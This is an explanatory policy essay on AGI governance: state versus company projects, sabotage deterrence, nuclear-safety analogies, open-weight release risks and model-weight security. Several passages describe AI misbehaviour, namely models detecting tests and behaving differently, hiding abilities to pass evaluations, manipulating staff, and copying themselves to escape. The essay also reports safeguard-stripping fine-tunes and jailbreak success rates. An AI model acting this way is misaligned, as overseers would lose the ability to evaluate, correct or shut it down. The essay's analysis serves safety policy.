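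A rival could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and might eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already applies to the leading AI powers. They point out that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the US didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the example also supports the view that rivals would hold back.

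Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual threats of sabotage could keep the peace if governments told one another in advance how they would respond to different steps, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. A state that expected sabotage would then have a reason not to make a sudden bid for dominance.

A centralised US project would be an obvious target for attack, because it would openly seek a decisive lead and put many of the country's chips under one command. But leaving AGI to companies wouldn't remove the motive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several corporate efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects". If China expected the US military to use a company's AGI, it would have much the same reason to sabotage the company.

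Barnett and Scher doubt that such threats would keep the situation stable. Countries would have to be able to monitor and disrupt one another's projects. Both are probably fairly easy while training takes many thousands of chips, but could become harder if developers find ways to use fewer. The projects' security would also have to keep out terrorists but not rival states. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this situation as high, the same as for a US national project.

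Supporters of a state project can better reply that a government can negotiate. It could promise to stop at a certain level of capability and let foreign inspectors check, while a company can't make such a promise for its country. Such a deal might well reduce the risk of sabotage, but only if the government were willing to give up the decisive lead it probably started the project to gain.

### What a careful state project would need

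Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safety features for a project that already existed and had reason to be cautious. Besides the expert board and reporting rules, she proposes checkpoints at four stages of a model's development:

- before the initial training starts
- after the initial training, before further training refines the model
- before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
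- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project would stop unless a supermajority of the board accepted the case, even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous. The nuclear industry works similarly. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that US reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

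To halt a training run, a member of the technical staff would call a senior colleague on duty. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so that it couldn't manipulate them into refusing. Keeping the run on hold would need approval from more senior people, which limits the damage a saboteur could do by raising false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it if they suspect a fault.

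She would also separate several jobs. One team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each checkpoint, and others would decide how much risk to accept. An audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. A separate intelligence division would track China's progress, because people building AGI might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The Manhattan Project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere, and according to Hastings-Woodhouse, several of its scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious.

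The intelligence division would prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project. A national laboratory would develop ways, such as controls built into chips, to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. If the US had to pause development for safety reasons, it could then offer China an agreement that both sides could verify.

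Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a firm limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research. If AI systems made research 30 times as fast, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work. The limit would probably be hard to keep because faster research is one of the main ways a project could extend its lead.

Many of these features don't require state ownership. A law could make companies present safety cases, protect employees who stop a training run, and admit outside auditors. A state project could more easily apply one set of rules to all American frontier development and connect technical decisions with intelligence and diplomacy.

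The design also conflicts with the most likely reason for a national project, which is to beat China. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to delay AGI until researchers found better methods, and a government trying to beat China would have a strong reason to weaken those rules.

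### What happened when US reactors changed owners

Nuclear power provides some evidence on whether a stronger profit motive makes a dangerous industry less safe. In the late 1990s many US states began opening their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had earned regulated returns that depended little on how efficiently they ran their plants. The new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety.

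Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. She compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at the reactors they kept, so she would not attribute an improvement shared by all American reactors to the sales. She also accounted for differences such as the plants' size and technology.

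Nobody can measure the chance of a meltdown directly, so Hausman used more common events that are probably related to it, including unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. She found that safety improved after the sales, although the estimates were imprecise because even these events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity, so the improvement didn't come simply from running the reactors less.

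Hausman's explanation is that safety problems cost the new owners more. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run, so an owner in a competitive market loses a lot of profit when a safety problem forces the plant to shut down. A utility with regulated prices could often pass its costs on to customers, so it lost less from a shutdown.

Lei and Tsai (2019) dispute the size of the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. When they corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in research on unplanned reactor shutdowns, the effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. On the published evidence, the sales don't seem to have made reactors less safe, but it is uncertain whether they made them safer.

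The study also doesn't compare governments with companies, because both the sellers and the buyers were private. The sellers were investor-owned utilities (Karney, 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*). The results may also differ in other countries. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that similar market reforms had very different effects on the reliability of reactors around the world, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but it matters here because Hausman's explanation depends on owners wanting to keep their plants running.

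Hausman warns that her result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner could skimp on maintenance and still keep the reactor running. She adds that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe and that a company might skip repairs at a plant it is about to close.

### Do public bodies follow safety rules?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how public and private organisations complied with US environmental laws. It covers about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It accounts for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

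The public organisations broke the rules more often than the private ones. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to break monitoring rules. Only about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance, so the 9% difference was about one percentage point.

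Konisky and Teodoro think public bodies find it harder than private ones to pay for compliance and have less to lose by breaking the rules. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, but the head of a public one must persuade politicians to provide the money. Fining a public body takes money from the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator usually can't threaten to close the body down. In their study, public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were 20% less likely to be fined than private ones.

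Public bodies can also ask politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then exempted the dam. An AGI project with the president's support would be even more likely to get an exemption. Konisky and Teodoro quote Wilson and Rachal's 1977 warning that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

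Clean air and water rules are very different from AGI safety, and most of the public water utilities were local. But the explanation applies quite directly to a national AGI project, because the government would have to inspect and punish itself.

### Accidents in secret weapons programmes

The US nuclear weapons complex is a closer comparison, because it combined new technology, secrecy and pressure to stay ahead of a rival. The government owned the plants and was responsible for safety inside them. In 1957 a plutonium fire at the Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, burned through filters meant to keep radioactive dust inside. People living nearby learned how far the contamination had spread only after another large fire in 1969, when independent scientists tested the soil.

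Some releases were deliberate. In December 1949, staff at Hanford in Washington State released radioactive iodine into the air for a military experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium production. The government didn't disclose the release until 1986. A company could also have hidden such a release, but keeping the records secret for 37 years would have been much harder.

The problems continued after the Cold War. In 1989 the Energy Department promised a new culture that would put safety and the environment first. More than three years later, *Cleanup Worker Protection at the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a report for Congress, found little evidence of progress and concluded that neither the department nor its contractors had fully accepted the change. *Living in Dose* (Cram 2016) describes a draft White House report from 2000 that found "credible evidence" of an increased risk of illness among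 American nuclear weapons workers.

Private contractors ran many of the plants, including Rocky Flats, so the record partly reflects their conduct as well as state ownership. They worked in secret, for a customer that wanted weapons quickly, and without an independent regulator able to close the plants. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the plants, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Energy Department doesn't have to accept its recommendations. The board she proposes for an AGI project would have binding powers.

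The Soviet biological weapons programme was more secretive still. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979, a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

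Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that nobody had replaced it before the next shift started. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, a basic maintenance error caused the leak. Secrecy then made the response worse, because officials couldn't tell doctors the true cause without revealing an illegal weapons programme. The programme continued for more than a decade after the leak.

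These cases show that a government can be careless without a profit motive, and that it can hide its accidents for a long time. They don't show that governments have more accidents than companies. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people, far more than the anthrax killed in Sverdlovsk. To compare accident rates, researchers would need to know how often each kind of owner did equally dangerous work, and secret programmes don't publish such figures.

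### What carries over to AI

A classified AGI project would share the conditions that made the weapons programmes dangerous. It would compete with a powerful rival, few outsiders would know what it was doing, and the government would be inspecting its own project. An elected government would probably face more criticism than the Soviet Union did, but being open to criticism didn't help at Rocky Flats and Hanford until outsiders found out what had happened.

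The reactor study applies less easily to AI. A reactor owner makes money by keeping an existing plant running, and electricity from one plant is as good as electricity from another. An AI company makes much of its money by offering a better model than its rivals, so it has a stronger reason to hurry. Also, no US regulator can shut down an unsafe model the way a nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor. If Congress created one, companies might have more to lose from an accident, and Hausman's explanation would fit them better.

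Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands advanced AI. They know which faults can lead to a meltdown, so they can learn from minor failures. An AI system could pass every test by hiding what it can do, and having had few small accidents would then be falsely reassuring.

An escaped AI system could also spread further than anthrax did. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended even though the authorities lied about its cause. An AI system that copied itself to other computers would spread more like a contagious disease, and a government that kept the escape secret would waste the time when other people could still stop it.

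## What happens to safety when anyone can download a powerful model?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, watch how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. But researchers can study the model and defenders can run it without anyone's permission. For most models so far, the benefits have probably outweighed the risks, because the models added little to what criminals could already do. That is becoming less true of hacking. In 2026, an open-weight model came close to the hacking ability of a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. Publishing an AGI's weights as soon as it was finished would be hard to justify, though a later release might be safe enough.

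### What a developer gives up

The company behind a closed model can screen requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it and correct a fault for every user at once. A developer that publishes weights loses these powers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that websites can stop offering a model but can't delete the copies people already have, and that the developer doesn't normally see what anyone does with them. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights soon spread on file-sharing networks.

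Developers mostly make models safer by training them to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download a model can train those refusals away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered copy for people with no technical skill to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, and Z.ai, which releases its own open models and so has an interest in defending them.

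Accidents also become harder to correct. A hospital that fine-tunes a model may accidentally weaken its safeguards. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but everyone who built on the old one has to choose to install it.

The cost of hardware still keeps some people from running powerful models themselves. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. Many users therefore rent access to them from hosting companies, which know what models they host and could watch for misuse. States and well-funded criminals can avoid these companies by buying their own equipment.

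### What users and researchers gain

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. To learn how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to examine the calculations inside it, and with a closed service they see only the answer. They can also repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones.

Users can adapt an open model to a language or profession that its developer neglected, and they can keep confidential records on their own machines. They also don't depend on a supplier that might change the model or switch it off. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Someone with a downloaded model could have kept using it after such a withdrawal.

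Users who don't depend on one supplier may still depend on one model. Kapoor and colleagues expect users to adapt open models in different ways, making AI more varied and less likely to fail everywhere at once. But Tse and colleagues warn that if thousands of products use the same few open models, they may all inherit the same hidden flaw.

Defenders can use open models when closed ones refuse to help, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July attack. Supporters of open release also compare it to Linux, an open-source operating system whose users find and fix one another's bugs. But Linux users want flaws fixed because those flaws endanger them, while a model without safeguards mainly endangers other people, and whoever is running it may have removed the safeguards on purpose.

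### A test of what each release adds

Marginal risk is the danger that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step test for it and applied it to several kinds of misuse. The table shows their answers for one of these, using a model to search software for flaws automatically.

| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
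| 1. Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states could look for flaws to attack |
| 2. Existing risk | How large is the danger without open models? | Already considerable, since attackers have automated tools and need only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of security, defenders' own search tools, and rewards for people who report flaws |
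| 4. Added risk | What evidence is there that open models make it worse? | No known case of an attacker succeeding with one |
| 5. New defences | How easily could defenders respond? | Fairly easily, because they can use models too and know their own systems better |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That defenders keep access to the best tools and use them, and that better models don't start to favour attackers |

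They concluded that open models added little risk here. The developer of a closed model could monitor it more closely, but might struggle to tell whether someone searching for flaws was an attacker or a defender.

The test doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from open image models, which people had already adapted to make fake sexual images of real women and girls. Of the seven earlier studies of misuse they checked, six had left out at least part of the analysis the test requires. Those six therefore hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, though the danger could still be real.

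### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Developers had usually tested open-weight language models in the form they planned to release, which provides little evidence of what an attacker could turn them into. So before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

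The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one copy of the model to be as good as possible at biology that could help someone make a weapon, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They then compared both copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

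After further training, the model refused almost no dangerous requests, and its other abilities hardly declined. The copy trained for biology improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

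The copy trained for hacking barely improved. It scored below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from weak security skills. These results were reassuring in 2025, but they also suggested that open models would become better hackers as developers made them better at long tasks in general.

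OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little risk, and this helped it decide to publish the weights. The company was judging its own product, but its comparison with rival open models probably overstated the added risk. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. They also admit that most of their tests measured harmless skills related to the dangerous ones and that their training data was limited, which means a better-equipped attacker might have got further.

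### What later tests found

By the summer of 2026, open models could do much more. In July, Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One part, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The other was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used before. The Decoder reported the results.

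| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws, out of 41, that the model used to take full control | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average number of steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with either test. Nobody was defending the simulated network, whereas a real company might well have noticed the intrusion. The testers also switched off the US models' filters, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the models' full ability.

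Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month. CAISI assessed it in September and found that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

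Anthropic ran its own comparison on ExploitBench. In 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on the Chrome browser 50 times and Anthropic's Mythos did so 56 times, a difference small enough to be chance. Kimi K3 never did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model had nearly caught up on this kind of task within about five months. Epoch AI measured a somewhat longer lag of six to seven months on other hacking tests in October.

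### Where the marginal-risk test strains

These results change some of the answers from 2024. Open models can now build attacks in addition to searching for flaws, and criminals or states appear to be trying them. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The attack may not have used an open-weight model, because open-source agent software can also run on a closed one.

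Defenders still have the best tools, as Kapoor and colleagues assumed, but only for the few months before open models catch up. That may not be enough time for hospitals and factories, which can be slow to install security fixes.

The answer also depends heavily on what the tester compares a new model with. GLM-5.3 adds little to hacking ability compared with Mythos, but much more compared with what criminals could actually use, since Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Filters on closed models sometimes fail, so the fairest comparison is somewhere between the two.

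Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new open model raises the chance of a serious attack by 5% over the level earlier releases left. Each release looks nearly harmless, but after 15 of them the chance has roughly doubled. A careless developer makes this worse, because once its model is public, other developers can argue that their own models add little risk. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase, and Tse and colleagues want them to review the trend across releases.

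Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the test covers only threats somebody has thought of and doesn't weigh the danger against the benefits of release. Both limits matter more for a powerful model, which may have abilities its developer missed. A company that discovers such an ability can withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

### Can developers leave out the dangerous knowledge?

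If people can train refusals away, a developer could try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as a group of volunteers, so an open community also contributed to this safety research.

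Researchers wrote a filter that removed documents containing terms connected with biological weapons. In one version, a small AI model then restored harmless documents that the filter had caught. The strictest version removed about 8% to 9% of the documents, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered text and compared them with one trained on the unfiltered text.

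The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered models did, but performed about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of scientific text on those topics. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards they tested.

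This is the most encouraging result on open-weight safety so far, but it has limits. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much, and that a determined attacker could easily continue. They expect good training material to be harder to find, since their own dataset cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tested small models with multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a frontier model that can do research.

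A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific passage with the question, the filtered models answered well. They found that a second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes such text, helped, but none of their defences withstood every combination of attacks. A later study reached a similar conclusion about tamper-resistant models in general, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

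Filtering only some of the dangerous material out of a model's training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking than against biological weapons, because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it a good programmer, while a model can be useful without knowing how to alter a virus.

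### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models, and the issue became more urgent when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Technology companies responded on 24 July with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined after the first version. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not.

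The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and can't easily trace altered copies. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that such models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to pay for more shared computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

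The letter also calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms. That approach works for most products because a company can recall a dangerous one. It works less well for model weights, which may be on thousands of computers by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

Amodei replied for Anthropic a few days later. Forlini reports that Amodei opposed a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective, but rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He wanted the US to limit chip exports to China, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and require stronger safety tests for both open and closed models.

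Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This supports Amodei's case for giving defenders a head start. But Anthropic chose who got that access. The Hugging Face case supports the letter, because a defender without such access may have only an open model to use.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

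Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, and in August it first gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons. Z.ai said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Such systems can protect a model on Z.ai's own servers, but people who download the weights can run it without them.

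By the time Anthropic published its report on 29 September, less than seven weeks later, the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. Tom's Hardware reported that the original GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, but an altered copy refused only 6% of them. Anthropic concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it accepted that defenders could benefit too.

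Tom's Hardware replied that the altered copy wasn't much of a discovery, because people often publish open models without safeguards. It also pointed out that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That others publish such copies hardly makes the release safer, but it suggests that Anthropic had found a weakness of open weights in general more than a failure specific to Z.ai. The computing requirement would hinder a lone hacker more than a state.

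In November, Tse and colleagues presented the same release as a practical example of careful staging. Neither source is neutral, since Z.ai helped write their framework and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

### Who profits from the warnings?

Critics find the timing of the closed companies' warnings suspicious. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, believes the companies have genuine safety concerns but also worry about cheaper Chinese models. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about those models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights at about the same time. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that the companies could form a "safety cartel" if governments let them write the rules.

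Rules against open models could protect closed companies even if nobody intended that. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models aren't inherently less secure, and that penalising them would favour closed developers and leave other countries to lead in open AI. The Cato Institute goes further and considers government restrictions a greater danger than the models. Its argument is stronger for the many less capable open models than for one that can build attacks on a browser.

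The letter's supporters have interests too. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which builds its services on other developers' models, benefit when those models are cheaper. OpenAI may want to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can sell.

These motives are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false. The American, British and Japanese government tests are more useful because those institutes don't sell models. The US wants to stay ahead of China, so CAISI isn't entirely neutral, but the Japanese test also points to a sharp rise in GLM-5.3's ability. The government tests are better at measuring what models can do than how often criminals will use them, and the disagreement is now mostly about criminal use.

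### China hasn't settled its policy

Chinese companies develop most of the leading open-weight models, so a decision in Beijing could affect their supply more than one in Washington could. In a speech in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but he also called for security and control and ended with a warning about loss of control over AI. Webster disagrees with observers who took the speech as support for open weights whatever the risk. Chinese rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight without explaining how to choose between them.

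The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but had allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster thinks it sees several advantages in this:

- Open models win goodwill abroad and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services.
- They help start-ups attract investors and staff.
- Chinese companies have too few chips to serve large numbers of users while also training new models, and people who download a model supply their own.
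- Cheap open models put pressure on the prices of American companies.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will change the policy. Someone could use an open model to write banned material, but would still have to spread it on Chinese platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they post. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a crackdown. When he wrote in August, the government may have been reassured by tests that put Chinese models well behind American ones, but GLM-5.3 has probably made those results less reassuring.

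China has also started to discuss how to release models, not just whether to. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a national standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties. But companies can choose whether to follow the recommendation, and the policy could still become much stricter or stay as it is.

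### Why the argument is about thresholds

Amodei, the letter's signatories and the framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI do not propose a general ban on open models. Most open models are too weak to add much danger, and a ban would mainly hurt researchers and small companies. A ban in one country also could not recall existing weights or stop foreign developers from publishing new ones.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban could even make the remaining models less safe. He expects the rest of the world to keep using cheap Chinese models, over which the US would have less influence. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for ability and safety. He also thinks China would take American safety proposals more seriously if the US had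 its own frontier open models subject to the same rules. His plan assumes that developers can build safeguards that survive release, which nobody has yet shown for a frontier model.

Tse and colleagues argue that the limit on how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to release should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can add filters after publication. Developers should judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded attacker could make from it. Their framework sorts models into zones.

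| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The danger is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The danger is tolerable only with extra precautions | Releases in stages, for example to vetted researchers or as an online service first |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspends the release |

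Tse and colleagues assign a model to a zone partly by how well society could withstand an attack, so the same model might be too dangerous this year but acceptable after companies have repaired the flaws it can find. This is the main argument for staged release, which gives defenders time to prepare.

The framework has no formula for adding up these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. That is a serious weakness when a release is permanent. If ten developers have similar models and nine judge them too dangerous to release, the tenth can still publish its own. A common threshold would help only if it applied to every developer and an outsider could check the result.

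A staged release also helps only if the delay is long enough. GLM-5.3's partners had less than seven weeks before everyone could download the model, very little time to find flaws, write fixes and get them installed. A longer delay would lose the developer customers, as delaying a closed model does, and give other developers more time to publish first.

### Would the case for openness survive at AGI level?

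An AGI could do nearly all the intellectual work of an attack, from choosing a target to hiding the evidence, and anyone with enough hardware could run many copies. Defenders would have the same help, but the outcome would depend heavily on how quickly they could use it. An AGI might repair a software flaw within hours, but people would still need months to test, make and distribute a vaccine against a new disease. An open release could therefore be disastrous because of the biological risk, even if the risk from hacking was tolerable.

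Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data would probably also protect people less with an AGI. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested lacked that knowledge because they weren't trained on certain documents. An AGI that could do research as well as a skilled scientist might find those documents or work out the answers itself.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be fair for current models. But if an AGI turned out to be misaligned, a company that had kept the weights could at least shut down the copies on its own servers. A developer that had published them would have to persuade every user to shut down their copies, including users who found the model too useful to give up.

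There would still be good reasons for openness. Closed AGI could leave great power with a few people, and outsiders would struggle to find faults in a system that only its owner could examine. Vetted researchers could do some of this testing on secure computers without the weights being made public, but the owner or a government would then decide who gets access.

Releasing an AGI's weights might be safe enough if stronger closed systems had already spent a year or two helping people repair software and prepare for outbreaks. By then, the older AGI might add little danger. But somebody would have to have built the stronger systems and kept them closed. An open community that reached AGI first would not have this protection, so a release would be most dangerous coming from open communities, the developers most committed to releasing weights.

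## Who could keep an AGI from being stolen, and what does secrecy cost?

Nobody can yet reliably protect an AI model from the most capable states. A government project could probably guard a finished AGI better than a company could, mainly because it could keep the model off the internet, while a company has to sell access. But governments have lost some of their most closely guarded secrets. Governments could also give several companies much of the same protection. Secrecy makes dangerous mistakes harder to find and can lead rivals to fear the worst.

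### What a rival could take

A rival could steal a model's weights, learn the research ideas behind it, or copy its abilities through distillation.

| What the rival takes | How it could get out | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hacker or employee copies very large files | Chips to run the model |
| Research ideas | Through code, documents, conversations or a change of job | Chips, data and staff to train a model |
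| Abilities | Through the answers that the model gives its users | A model of its own and chips to train it |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), concentrates on weights partly because stealing them would save a thief the whole cost of training. The thief could also run the model without the developer's restrictions. But weights are easier to guard than ideas, because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Suppose they fill two terabytes, and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the data centre. The model could still send its users about 250,000 tokens a second, but copying the weights out would take at least 23 days. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work.

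An idea can leak much faster. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal one. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what they need for their own work.

Stolen weights also go out of date once the leader trains a better model, whereas a good idea can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But AGI weights could be an exception, since a thief with enough chips could use the stolen AGI to research its successor.

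### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels according to which attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
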